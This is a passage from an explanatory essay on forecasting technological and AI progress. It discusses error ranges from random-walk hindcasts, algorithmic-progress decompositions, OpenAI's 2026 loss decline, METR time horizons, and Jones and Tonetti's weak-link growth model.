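The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks, because each year adds one with variance K². The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of m noisy changes has variance K²/m, and the forecast repeats the same error τ times, which multiplies that variance by τ². The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for estimating K from the same few observations, and it applies only when m is greater than 3.

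With 15 past changes (m), yearly noise of 0.15 and a ten-year horizon (τ), τ + τ²/m is 10 + 6.7, or 16.7. Multiplying by 14/12 gives 19.4, and multiplying that by 0.15² gives 0.44. The square root is 0.66, so a typical miss is a factor of e^0.66, or 1.9, in either direction.

| Years ahead | From future shocks (τ) | From misjudged drift (τ²/m) | Standard error in logs | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
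| 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.7 | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 26.7 | 1.11 | 3.0 |

Beyond 15 years, the error in the estimated drift adds more to the forecast error than all the future shocks combined, because the forecast then covers a longer period than the data.

The significance of a factor of 1.9 depends on how fast the technology is improving. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. Noise of 0.15 is therefore typical of a technology whose log cost falls by about 0.17 a year. After ten years its cost should be 18 percent of today's, with a one-standard-error range of 9 to 35 percent and a 95 percent range of 5 to 68 percent. A buyer can be confident that the technology will get cheaper but should not sign a contract that depends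 on the size of the drop.

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Fifteen observations of one technology give very little information about ten-year errors. Farmer and Lafond addressed this by pooling many technologies in a hindcast, a test that gives a forecasting method only past data and scores it on what followed. For each technology, they took a past year, estimated the drift and noise from the five preceding changes, and forecast each later year in the record, up to twenty years ahead. They then repeated this from the next year. Five changes is a very short window, but many of the records have only 15 or 20 points, and a short window leaves more years to forecast.

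The raw misses are not comparable. A miss of 0.3 would be extraordinary for American milk, whose yearly noise is 0.02, but routine for DNA sequencing, whose noise is 0.83. So they divided each miss by the technology's estimated noise and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. If the random walk describes the data well, the rescaled misses for all technologies and horizons should follow the same bell-shaped curve, Student's t distribution.

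They did so fairly well, and better once Farmer and Lafond allowed shocks to persist, so that one good year tends to follow another. Persistence widens the range. If half of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change, the ten-year factor in the example rises from 1.9 to about 2.4.

Some of the technologies had trend breaks during the period, which Farmer and Lafond did not model. These breaks still caused some of the forecast errors, so an error range fitted to those errors already allows for breaks of the usual size and frequency. This is the method's main advantage over an expert's best guess. Farmer and Lafond note that experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Those forecasts had no tested error range.

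Of the 53 technologies, 39 come from the chemical industry, and none of the data measures what an AI system can do. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known which ones to drop. The results changed little when Farmer and Lafond removed various parts of the data, but that does not test how restoring the 13 technologies would change them.

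Wright's law, an older rule, relates cost to the number of units ever produced instead of to the calendar. Lafond, Farmer and five colleagues ran similar hindcasts on it in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). Although it uses more information about the technology, it did only slightly better than the time trend. When one method was too optimistic, the other usually was too, and by a similar amount, so averaging the two would remove little of the error. Lafond's later review of a decade's work on such models, *Forecasting Technological Progress*, covers experience curves, diffusion curves and patent networks as well as cost trends. The approach now covers more kinds of data, but it still consists of fitting a time series and reporting how far off it may be.

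### Counting a breakthrough twice

Any long trend already includes the effects of breakthroughs made during the period it covers, as does the BLS assumption that progress will continue at its historical pace. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds a breakthrough counts that breakthrough twice.

Suppose that small steps raise the natural log of a technology's performance by 0.10 a year, and that one breakthrough per decade, on average, doubles performance, which adds 0.69 to the log. Over thirty years the measured trend is about 0.17 a year. Extending that trend for ten years gives a 5.4-fold gain, which already includes the one breakthrough expected in a typical decade.

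| What the forecaster extends | Projected ten-year gain | Breakthroughs assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps only | 2.7× | 0 |
| The thirty-year trend | 5.4× | 1 |
| The thirty-year trend, plus a breakthrough | 10.9× | 2 |
| A five-year trend that happened to include a breakthrough | 10.9× | 2 |

The last row contains the same mistake, although it doesn't mention a breakthrough. Someone who measures the trend just after a big advance, over a short window, assumes that an advance of that size will come every five years.

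The error range also accounts for the irregular timing of breakthroughs. If they arrive at random at a rate of 0.1 a year, they alone give yearly changes a standard deviation of about 0.22. A range based on that variation covers both a decade with no breakthrough and a decade with two.

Adding a breakthrough to a projected trend is legitimate if the record contains none. In this example, a five-year window has a 61 percent chance of containing no breakthroughs, in which case its trend reflects only small steps. If the record does contain breakthroughs, the forecaster needs evidence that future ones will be larger or more frequent.

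### Where AI's algorithmic progress came from

Progress in AI algorithms is a well-known trend on which to test this method. According to a 2024 estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Many AI forecasts extend that trend as a smooth exponential. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind it.

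The researchers removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time, such as a newer activation function or optimiser, and measured how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying the individual estimates predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over a pre-transformer model, while the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Even including other studies' estimates for what the researchers could not test, the total gain was below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

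They found most of the missing gain by varying the size of the models. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced after 2017, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They extended the resulting curves to 2023 training budgets, which gave the following breakdown. The last column uses logarithms because the gains multiply.

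| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, in logs |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The switch to transformers, a single design change, therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. This conflicts with Genewein and colleagues' finding that algorithms have improved mostly through many small changes. Gundlach and colleagues' figure is below the 22,000 estimate by a factor of 6.5, and small changes they missed could explain the difference. But even if small changes explained all of it, the switch to transformers would still account for 59 percent of the total progress.

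The extrapolation is the weak point because the largest models tested had about 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model in 2023. A small difference in the slope measured on small models becomes a large difference in the projection for large ones. The two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain when the gap between the two slopes was varied by 25 percent in either direction.

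A total factor of 3,360 over eleven years is a factor of 2.1 a year, or about 1,600 over ten years. A forecaster who publishes that number has already assumed another advance on the scale of the transformer. Adding "a new transformer" to the extended trend counts that advance twice, multiplying by another 352 to give well over 500,000. Without the transformer, the remaining changes come to only 23 percent a year, or a factor of about 8 over ten years.

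That last figure is probably too low, because Gundlach and colleagues left improvements in training data out of their total. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's public training recipe with every year's public dataset from 2019 to 2025, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times per year. That period began after the transformer was introduced and contains nothing comparable to it.

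Their models were small too, and they point out that small models benefit most from careful data selection, since large ones have room for almost anything useful. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of much research on model design, which has mainly kept training stable at larger scales. Still, their result suggests both accounts of AI progress are partly right. The transformer dominates any period that includes 2017, but after 2019 many small improvements, mostly to data, may have kept the rate nearly as high.

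Gundlach and colleagues report that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing used, from a factor of about 77 at 2017 computing budgets to over 350 at 2023 budgets. Companies raised these budgets by a fairly steady percentage each year, so a single invention kept producing what looked like steady algorithmic progress long after its discovery. If budgets stopped growing, much of that progress would stop too, even with the same number of researchers. Farmer and Lafond did not have to face this problem with chemicals.

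The measured rate can also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage grows by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a factor of two when measured against an ordinary transformer. The 63 percent figure is therefore a badly misleading measure of the speed of current research.

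*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens the usual measure of algorithmic progress to total factor productivity, because both are the growth left over after subtracting measured inputs. The paper also argues, in an appendix, that the standard calculation is wrong when new algorithms work best at large scale. In the extreme case, a sudden leap in algorithms would bring only a limited gain until there was enough computing capacity to use it. The timing of part of a breakthrough's effect could then depend on when data centres are built, even if the breakthrough itself has no date.

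Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that estimates of the current rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. He adds that the rate may fall because researchers can find each idea only once. They have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between model size and data, and they can't repeat either gain. Patel and Han mention that the rate may instead rise, because automated researchers could do well at work like testing one dataset against another. For a ten-year projection, the tenfold disagreement about the current rate matters at least as much as either argument. Farmer and Lafond's formula does not include this disagreement because they took the yearly cost figures as given.

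### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI's published record of pretraining loss is a hard test for any trend method. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to compute this loss, also called log-perplexity. If a model is given the words "I really like" and the next word is "chocolate", its loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The model's overall loss is the average over every word or word fragment in the test text. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

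Pachocki argues for tracking this number because he thinks most of what AI systems can do comes from prediction, and other techniques mainly put it to use. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. The typical probability these models gave to the right answer therefore rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent.

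The sevenfold acceleration, from 0.022 a year to 0.156 a year after February 2026, comes from two straight lines that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to OpenAI's record. They left the company's unreleased internal model out of the fit. The record covers 13 models, all scored on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code.

The slow decline before the break was hardly a trend, because its rate of 0.022 a year averages one early drop and a long plateau. From late 2022 to February 2026, the fall adds up to about 0.07, roughly the size of the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later.

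Part of the plateau may be an artefact of a change in OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into fragments, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this change. If the new fragments were longer, each would be harder to guess, and the loss would look worse than it was. Correcting for that would make the earlier decline steeper and the acceleration smaller.

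### Whether an error range would have covered it

Log-perplexity is already a logarithm, so it can replace log cost in Farmer and Lafond's formula. A forecaster in February 2026 would have had roughly four yearly changes, a fall of 0.08 followed by three years of almost no change. (These figures are rounded and leave out GPT-4.5, an unusually large model.) The average fall is 0.02 a year and the noise is 0.04. Farmer and Lafond fitted a relation between speed of improvement and noise to very different technologies, and it gives almost the same noise, 0.035.

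For the nine months to November, the forecast would have been a fall of about 0.015. The actual fall, on the steeper fitted line, was about 0.117. With only four observations, the 95 percent range runs from a fall of 0.135 to a rise of 0.105, so it would have narrowly included the actual fall. A miss at least this large in either direction had about a 7 percent chance.

The range contained the actual result mainly because the shortage of data made it wide. A forecaster who treated the noise of 0.04 as exact, rather than as an estimate from four numbers, would have put the chance of such a miss below 1 percent. But the wide range is nearly useless for planning, because ten years ahead it extends 0.75 in each direction, when the loss itself was only about 0.9.

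A longer record would have made the range more useful but the method slower to respond. After fourteen years at 0.022 and one at 0.156, the fifteen-year average is only 0.031. The forecast would start from the new, lower level of loss, because gains in a random walk are permanent, but it would assume that the fast progress was over. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that errors can grow much faster than their formula implies if the drift keeps changing, though they saw little sign of this in their 53 technologies. AI research that increasingly automates itself might be different, but nine months of data from one company aren't enough to establish that.

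The choice of rate makes a large difference. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. The table gives the time for the loss to fall from 0.76 to that range.

| Rate the forecaster extends | Fall per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| Whole period, late 2022 to November 2026 | 0.047 | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
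| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months | 6 months |

The middle row fits gw's view that OpenAI applied two years of delayed research all at once. If so, the plateau and the plunge are parts of the same trend, and neither rate is a good guide alone. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, which seems fair, since a backlog could explain the pattern without any change in how fast researchers make discoveries.

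The fastest rate cannot last through a ten-year projection. A loss of 0.76 that fell by 0.156 a year would reach zero in less than five years, but it cannot reach zero because no model can predict every fragment of code it has not seen. The decline has to slow well before then, although capability gains might not slow with it.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan stressed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), when he published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also declines. He still called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Measures of finished work are more relevant to an economic projection, and they have behaved differently. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability did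 not break trend when the loss did. Researchers at METR, the evaluation group where Cotra and her colleagues made their calculation, offer only a hypothesis for this difference, which is that models vary in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

Even on the capability indices, a forecaster can easily count one advance twice. A commenter in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models roughly doubled their rate of improvement in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The leading edge of the field did not speed up fourfold. The commenter suspects that both companies benefited from the same advance, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, about a year apart. If so, a forecaster who recorded two breakthroughs in two years would estimate an arrival rate twice as high as the evidence supports.

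## Why progress in one field does not carry over to others

OpenAI measured its loss on samples of its own code, so the steep decline of 2026 is evidence about how well its models predict code. Fast progress in one field often does not carry over to AI in general or to the economy. People may have noticed the first field only because it was advancing fast. Its results may be unusually easy to check, or its usual measure may differ from what customers pay for. Other fields may also lack its data or have to wait for physical trials.

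Productivity growth can differ widely between fields. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put TFP growth in American computer and electronics manufacturing at 12.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2017. Over the same period it was 1.7 percent a year in car manufacturing and in retailing, although both industries bought plenty of computers. In thirty years, the first rate multiplies productivity by about 46 and the second by less than 2.

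### Fields that people notice because they are fast

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, point out that the council had data on just one example, programs that solve systems of linear equations. To find out whether that example was typical, they went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and identified 113 families of algorithms, each containing all the algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if it needed fewer steps in the worst case as the problem grew.

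About half of the families had barely improved. At the other extreme, 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, mostly because someone had found a way around a calculation that grew exponentially with the size of the problem. The results also depend on how large a problem the user wants to solve:

| Size of the problem | Improvement per year in the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
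|---|---|---|
| One thousand items | 6% | 18% |
| One million items | 15% | 30% |
| One billion items | 28% | 43% |

Progress within a family was also irregular. After the first algorithm, the average family had 1.44 improvements in its history, so a typical family improved in one or two jumps with long gaps between them. Anyone who extrapolates from a family because it has just improved will overestimate progress in other families and in that same family over the next decade.

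A static family isn't necessarily a failure, since some had already reached the mathematical optimum. Researchers may also have put much of their effort into approximate methods, which Sherry and Thompson left out. But Sherry and Thompson's sample is systematic, so it is better evidence than any collection of striking cases.

Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy and technology, makes the same point about technology in general in IEEE Spectrum's *Moore’s Curse*. He argues that the success of microchips has led people to expect similar progress everywhere. These are some of the rates he calculated:

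| What improved | Period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Components on a chip | once doubling settled at 18 months | 46% |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | 5.6% |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 2.6% |
| Fuel efficiency of new American cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% |
| American corn yields | since 1950 | 2% |
| Energy needed per tonne of steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% |

Over ten years, the first rate gives about a hundredfold improvement, while the rate for corn gives 22 percent. The travel figure shows that progress may not continue at its past rate even within one field. If speeds had kept rising as they did from the ocean liners of 1900 to the Boeing 707 of 1958, airliners would have flown at about 20,000 kilometres an hour by 2014, but they still fly at roughly the speed of the 707.

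Smil also chose which examples to include, and the ones he chose improved slowly. He describes energy as one of the slow basic industries, yet the solar modules that Farmer and Lafond studied became about 13 percent cheaper every year for almost six decades. His list shows that large parts of the economy improve by 2 or 3 percent a year, but it doesn't show that they can't improve faster.

### The length of tasks AI can finish

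The best comparison of AI progress across fields is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR originally measured this on software and research tasks. For this paper, it took nine existing benchmarks with public scores, estimated how long a person would need for each task, and fitted the same kind of curve to each benchmark. It handled Tesla's self-driving software separately, using the time between failures.

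| Domain | Time horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | about the same |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | – | about 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | no meaningful figure | – |

(Models could already answer most questions about hour-long videos, but longer videos were hardly any more difficult, so a time horizon means little there.)

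AI's time horizon was shorter for computer use than for software, but it grew at a similar rate. If both horizons double every four months, a 50-fold gap amounts to a delay of just under two years, which is about what METR reports. A forecaster could therefore have used software as a guide to computer use, with a two-year lag. Self-driving improved more slowly than software, so the gap between them widens every year. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, while one that doubles every twenty months grows 8-fold.

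METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential, which is some evidence that AI improves at everything. But it warns that its sample favours domains where AI improves quickly. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily improve AI's performance on them through reinforcement learning, and the people who build benchmarks may prefer subjects where they expect progress soon. Self-driving was the only domain that METR didn't measure with a benchmark, and it showed the slowest progress. This single case is what one would expect if benchmarks overstate how fast AI improves.

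The measure can also miss what customers pay for. On a benchmark of freelance software jobs with real prices, METR found no significant relationship between a job's price and whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it. METR also notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that these benchmarks leave out most of the skills those occupations require. Even in software, an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours than to what someone who knows the job could do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

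### A mathematical result and a drug

The mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 took about three hours of computing each, on average, and a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for anything outside the machine. A drug has to be tested in patients. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (progressive scarring of the lungs). The company used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule, and it calls the trial the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI.

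Insilico Medicine says it typically takes 12 to 18 months to get from the start of a project to a candidate drug, compared with two and a half to four years by traditional methods. After that, its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters, "you're moving with the speed of traffic." Proffitt (2026) gives the timetable for one of the company's drugs in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. Insilico identified the drug's target protein at the end of 2019. It expects to enrol the last of the Phase III trial's 320 patients in November 2028, treat each for 52 weeks, and have first results in December 2029. Approval could follow in September 2030.

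That is nearly eleven years from target to approval. If AI saved one to three years at the beginning, the drug would otherwise have taken twelve to fourteen, so AI shortened the whole process by roughly 10 to 20 percent. Making the early stage instantaneous would save only another year or so. AI might also help with the later stages, for instance by finding suitable patients sooner, but it can't shorten a 52-week treatment.

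Approval is also far from certain. In the earlier Phase 2a trial, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had just 71 patients across four groups, and its main purpose was to test safety. Finding out whether the drug works over a year requires treating patients for that long.

Slow clinical trials make it easier for someone making a ten-year projection to estimate when new drugs will arrive. If AI identified a new target at the end of 2027 and the drug moved at rentosertib's pace, it would reach patients in 2038. A forecaster can therefore expect a burst of AI discoveries in biology and still leave most of the resulting drugs out of the period to 2036, unless regulators change what they require.

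### How well one benchmark predicts another

There is good evidence that progress does carry over. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even in different subjects. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other categories. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 would mean that the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as its rank on another coding benchmark does.

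Squaring 0.68 gives 0.46, so a model's rank in one category accounts for a little under half of the variation in its rank in another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar figure from another method. The single weighted combination of benchmarks that best explains the differences between models captured about half of the variance.

This common factor has two possible explanations, which imply different things for a forecast. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that whatever raises it improves everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. In that case, progress in one field does not help the others, and each gain takes separate work.

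Epoch finds some evidence for the second explanation in the scores of Anthropic's Claude models, which did unusually well at multi-step computer tasks and less well at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern fits the company's focus on coding. Epoch considers this evidence weak, and the truth may well be a mixture of explanations. If developers do pay for each gain, fields with little training data or few paying customers could stay behind for a long time.

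The correlations can also be high even when models improve much faster at some tasks than at others. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates pushes them up, because a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost anything. In the extreme case where every new model is better than the last at two tasks, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly 1, even if ability at one task doubles every three months and at the other every twenty. After five years, the first would have improved about a millionfold and the second eightfold. The benchmarks also test only things that a computer can do and score, so they can't show whether progress carries over to nursing.

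News from one field deserves some weight, but how much depends on why the forecaster noticed that field. Suppose that the rates of progress in twenty fields vary around a historical average, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two fields. (Nobody has measured this correlation, so 0.5 is only an illustration.) If a forecaster picks a field at random and finds that its progress is two standard deviations faster than average, the best guess for each of the others is one standard deviation faster. If the forecaster noticed the same field because it made the news as the fastest of the twenty, the best guess for the others is only about half a standard deviation faster, since the fastest of twenty fields is usually well above average even when the fields overall are not.

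### How uneven progress adds up

A forecaster who knew every field's rate of progress would still have to combine the rates, and an ordinary average gives the wrong answer when the tasks depend on each other. Suppose making a product takes 30 minutes of one task and 30 minutes of another, and AI makes the first task ten times as fast. The product now takes 3 + 30 = 33 minutes instead of 60, so output per hour rises by a factor of 60 ÷ 33, or about 1.8. If the first task took no time, the product would still take 30 minutes, so speeding up that task alone can at most double output.

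For two equally weighted tasks whose productivity rises by factors a and b, output rises by their harmonic mean:

2 ÷ (1/a + 1/b)

The ordinary average of 10 and 1 is 5.5, three times the correct answer. The harmonic mean also shows which further improvements would raise output most. Once the first task is ten times as fast, another 10 percent improvement in it raises output by less than 1 percent, while a 10 percent improvement in the second task, now the weak link, raises output by 9 percent.

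### Jones and Tonetti's model

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two growth economists at Stanford, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. Their model has a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0 tasks are useful only in fixed proportions. At σ = 1 or above, no task is essential. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

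(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

When s and σ are both one half, the result is 2, the same limit as in the two-task example. The table gives the formula's results for larger and smaller parts of the economy.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19× | 1.5× | 3.4× |
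| Half the economy | 50% | 1.35× | 2× | 8× |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6× | 20× | 8,000× |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, which makes even infinitely productive software worth less than 1 percent of GDP. They take this value from studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. One review of that literature puts the average at 0.3, though some recent estimates are as high as 0.7. The choice of σ changes the result for software very little, but has an enormous effect once AI can do most things.

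Their most direct evidence that σ is below 1 is that the share of American business income going to computers and related equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, despite a huge increase in computing power. If tasks were easy to substitute, the economy would have shifted its spending toward computing as it became cheaper.

Weak links alone do not justify a tiny allowance for AI. If AI took over all cognitive work within ten years, output would be 19 percent higher even at σ = 0.3, while CBO expects AI to add only 1 percent by 2036. But under the model, forecasters cannot assume that the whole economy will advance as fast as its fastest field.

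The table holds the set of automated tasks fixed, but Jones and Tonetti let that set grow in their full model. Research produces ideas, which improve machines faster than they improve people. As machines improve, firms use them for more tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more research. This loop speeds up growth, while the tasks that people still perform slow it down.

They fit the model to American data since 1950. To estimate how many tasks machines had taken over by each date, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic. On these estimates, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87 percent of TFP growth since then would not have happened. Improving machines at the tasks they already did would have added little, because growth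 depended on automating new tasks.

They then run the model forward twice, once assuming that machines keep improving as they have across private business and once assuming that the whole economy becomes like the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
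| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

(Infinite income means that the model has broken down. Nobody expects it to happen.) The second column assumes that all industries match the fastest one's pace, and growth still takes well over a decade to approach 10 percent. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that faster growth comes only after AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links. His example is that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

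These numbers come from a March 2026 draft, where they are marked as subject to change, and they have since changed. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog that discussed the paper in July, gives the 2040 growth rate in the fastest scenario as 13 percent.

In the private-business version, Jones and Tonetti also compare an economy where machines eventually do everything with one where 3 percent of tasks always need people. Growth explodes in the first and falls to a low rate in the second, but the two paths look the same for about 75 years. Whether some work will always need people, a question that takes up much of the public argument about AI, therefore has almost no effect on a ten-year projection, which depends heavily on how fast machines improve at ordinary tasks.

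### Whether research can fix the slow tasks

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks the model is a reasonable account of past automation but won't persuade anyone who expects AI to transform growth. One of his objections is that research in the model improves all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, improvements are worth the most at a weak link, so companies have a strong incentive to aim research there.

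The two-task example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a research budget could make one task ten times as productive, or both tasks 3.2 times as productive. Spending it all on one task multiplies output by 1.8, while splitting it multiplies output by 3.2. But this assumes that research works equally well on both tasks. Suppose instead that the slow task responds only a quarter as strongly, so the whole budget would make it just 1.8 times as productive. The best possible split then multiplies output by 1.9, slightly more than spending it all on the other task.

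Coey's objection is therefore strong where a task is slow because nobody has worked on it, and weak otherwise. METR's comparison may include one such neglected task. In one computer-use benchmark, 75 percent of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, which looks like something developers could fix once they had a reason to. Clinical trials, however, are slow even though drug companies have had strong incentives to speed them up for decades. The rentosertib trial will still take more than three years from first dose to first results.

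Coey also objects that AI may speed up research itself. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the number of new ideas each year is proportional to R^λ × Q^φ, where R is spending on research and Q is the stock of existing ideas. They set λ to 1 and φ to −2, so each time the stock doubles, the same spending produces a quarter as many new ideas, because the easier ones have already been found. Coey suggests that AI could raise both λ and φ by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

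The long-run result is very sensitive to φ. Growth accelerates without limit if the overall strength of the loop from ideas to output and back, which is proportional to λ ÷ (1 − φ), is above 1. In the private-business version, the strength is 0.95. Raising φ from −2 to −1.8 and changing nothing else would push it above 1, and raising φ to −1 would bring it to about 1.4. No one knows φ to within 0.2, let alone how AI will change it. Over ten years, though, a small change in φ would have little effect, because the loop takes decades to build up.

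Coey also points out that the model has no digital workers. If companies could copy an AI worker as easily as they buy a server, the number of workers on the slow tasks could grow faster than the population. This would help only with tasks the AI worker could do, so the benefit would still depend on which fields AI reaches. He concedes that suggesting these extensions is far easier than building a model with them.

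Bayesian Investor expects a growth rate of at least 30 percent by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, and attributes the difference to automation arriving earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Much of the disagreement is about when automation will arrive, and fast progress in mathematics or software can settle that only for similar tasks.

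## Tracking progress across many fields at once

To find out whether AI is advancing on a broad front or only in a few fields, a forecaster has to watch slow fields as well as fast ones. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the fields before looking at how fast each one is improving.
2. Choose a measure for each field and write down the exact test conditions.
3. Convert every measure to the same unit.
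4. Weight the fields by their size in the economy.
5. Fix the update dates, and decide beforehand how large a change will count as a trend break.

### Listing the fields first

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, chart the doubling times of various measures of AI performance, research and investment. Several double faster than Moore's law. But the chart includes only measures that grew exponentially, so it can't show how common fast growth is.

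The simplest protection is to use a list that someone else drew up for another purpose, such as the industries in the national accounts or the occupations in BLS's tables. A forecaster who can follow only 50 of them can draw 50 at random, giving larger ones a better chance of being picked. After that, a field stays on the list whatever its results.

Some fields will have no usable measure of AI progress. For instance, METR's comparison across domains covered few of the skills that nursing requires. Dropping nursing and spreading its weight over the other fields would assume that AI is improving at nursing as fast as it is in those fields. It is safer to report how much is unmeasured, for example by stating that the measured fields cover 60 percent of employment.

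The list also needs a way to grow, since few people in 2010 would have included text generation. Forecasters can add new fields at a fixed yearly review and count their data only from that date. Including earlier data would bring in the rapid growth that got those fields noticed.

### One unit for every field

The most convenient unit is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of performance, which Farmer and Lafond used for costs. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a forecaster can split a rate into its causes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better hardware multiplies computing per dollar by 1.5, investment grows by a factor of 2.5, and algorithms become three times as efficient. In logs these are 0.41, 0.92 and 1.10, which add up to 2.42, or about an elevenfold yearly increase in effective computing power. Genewein and colleagues round this down to ten.

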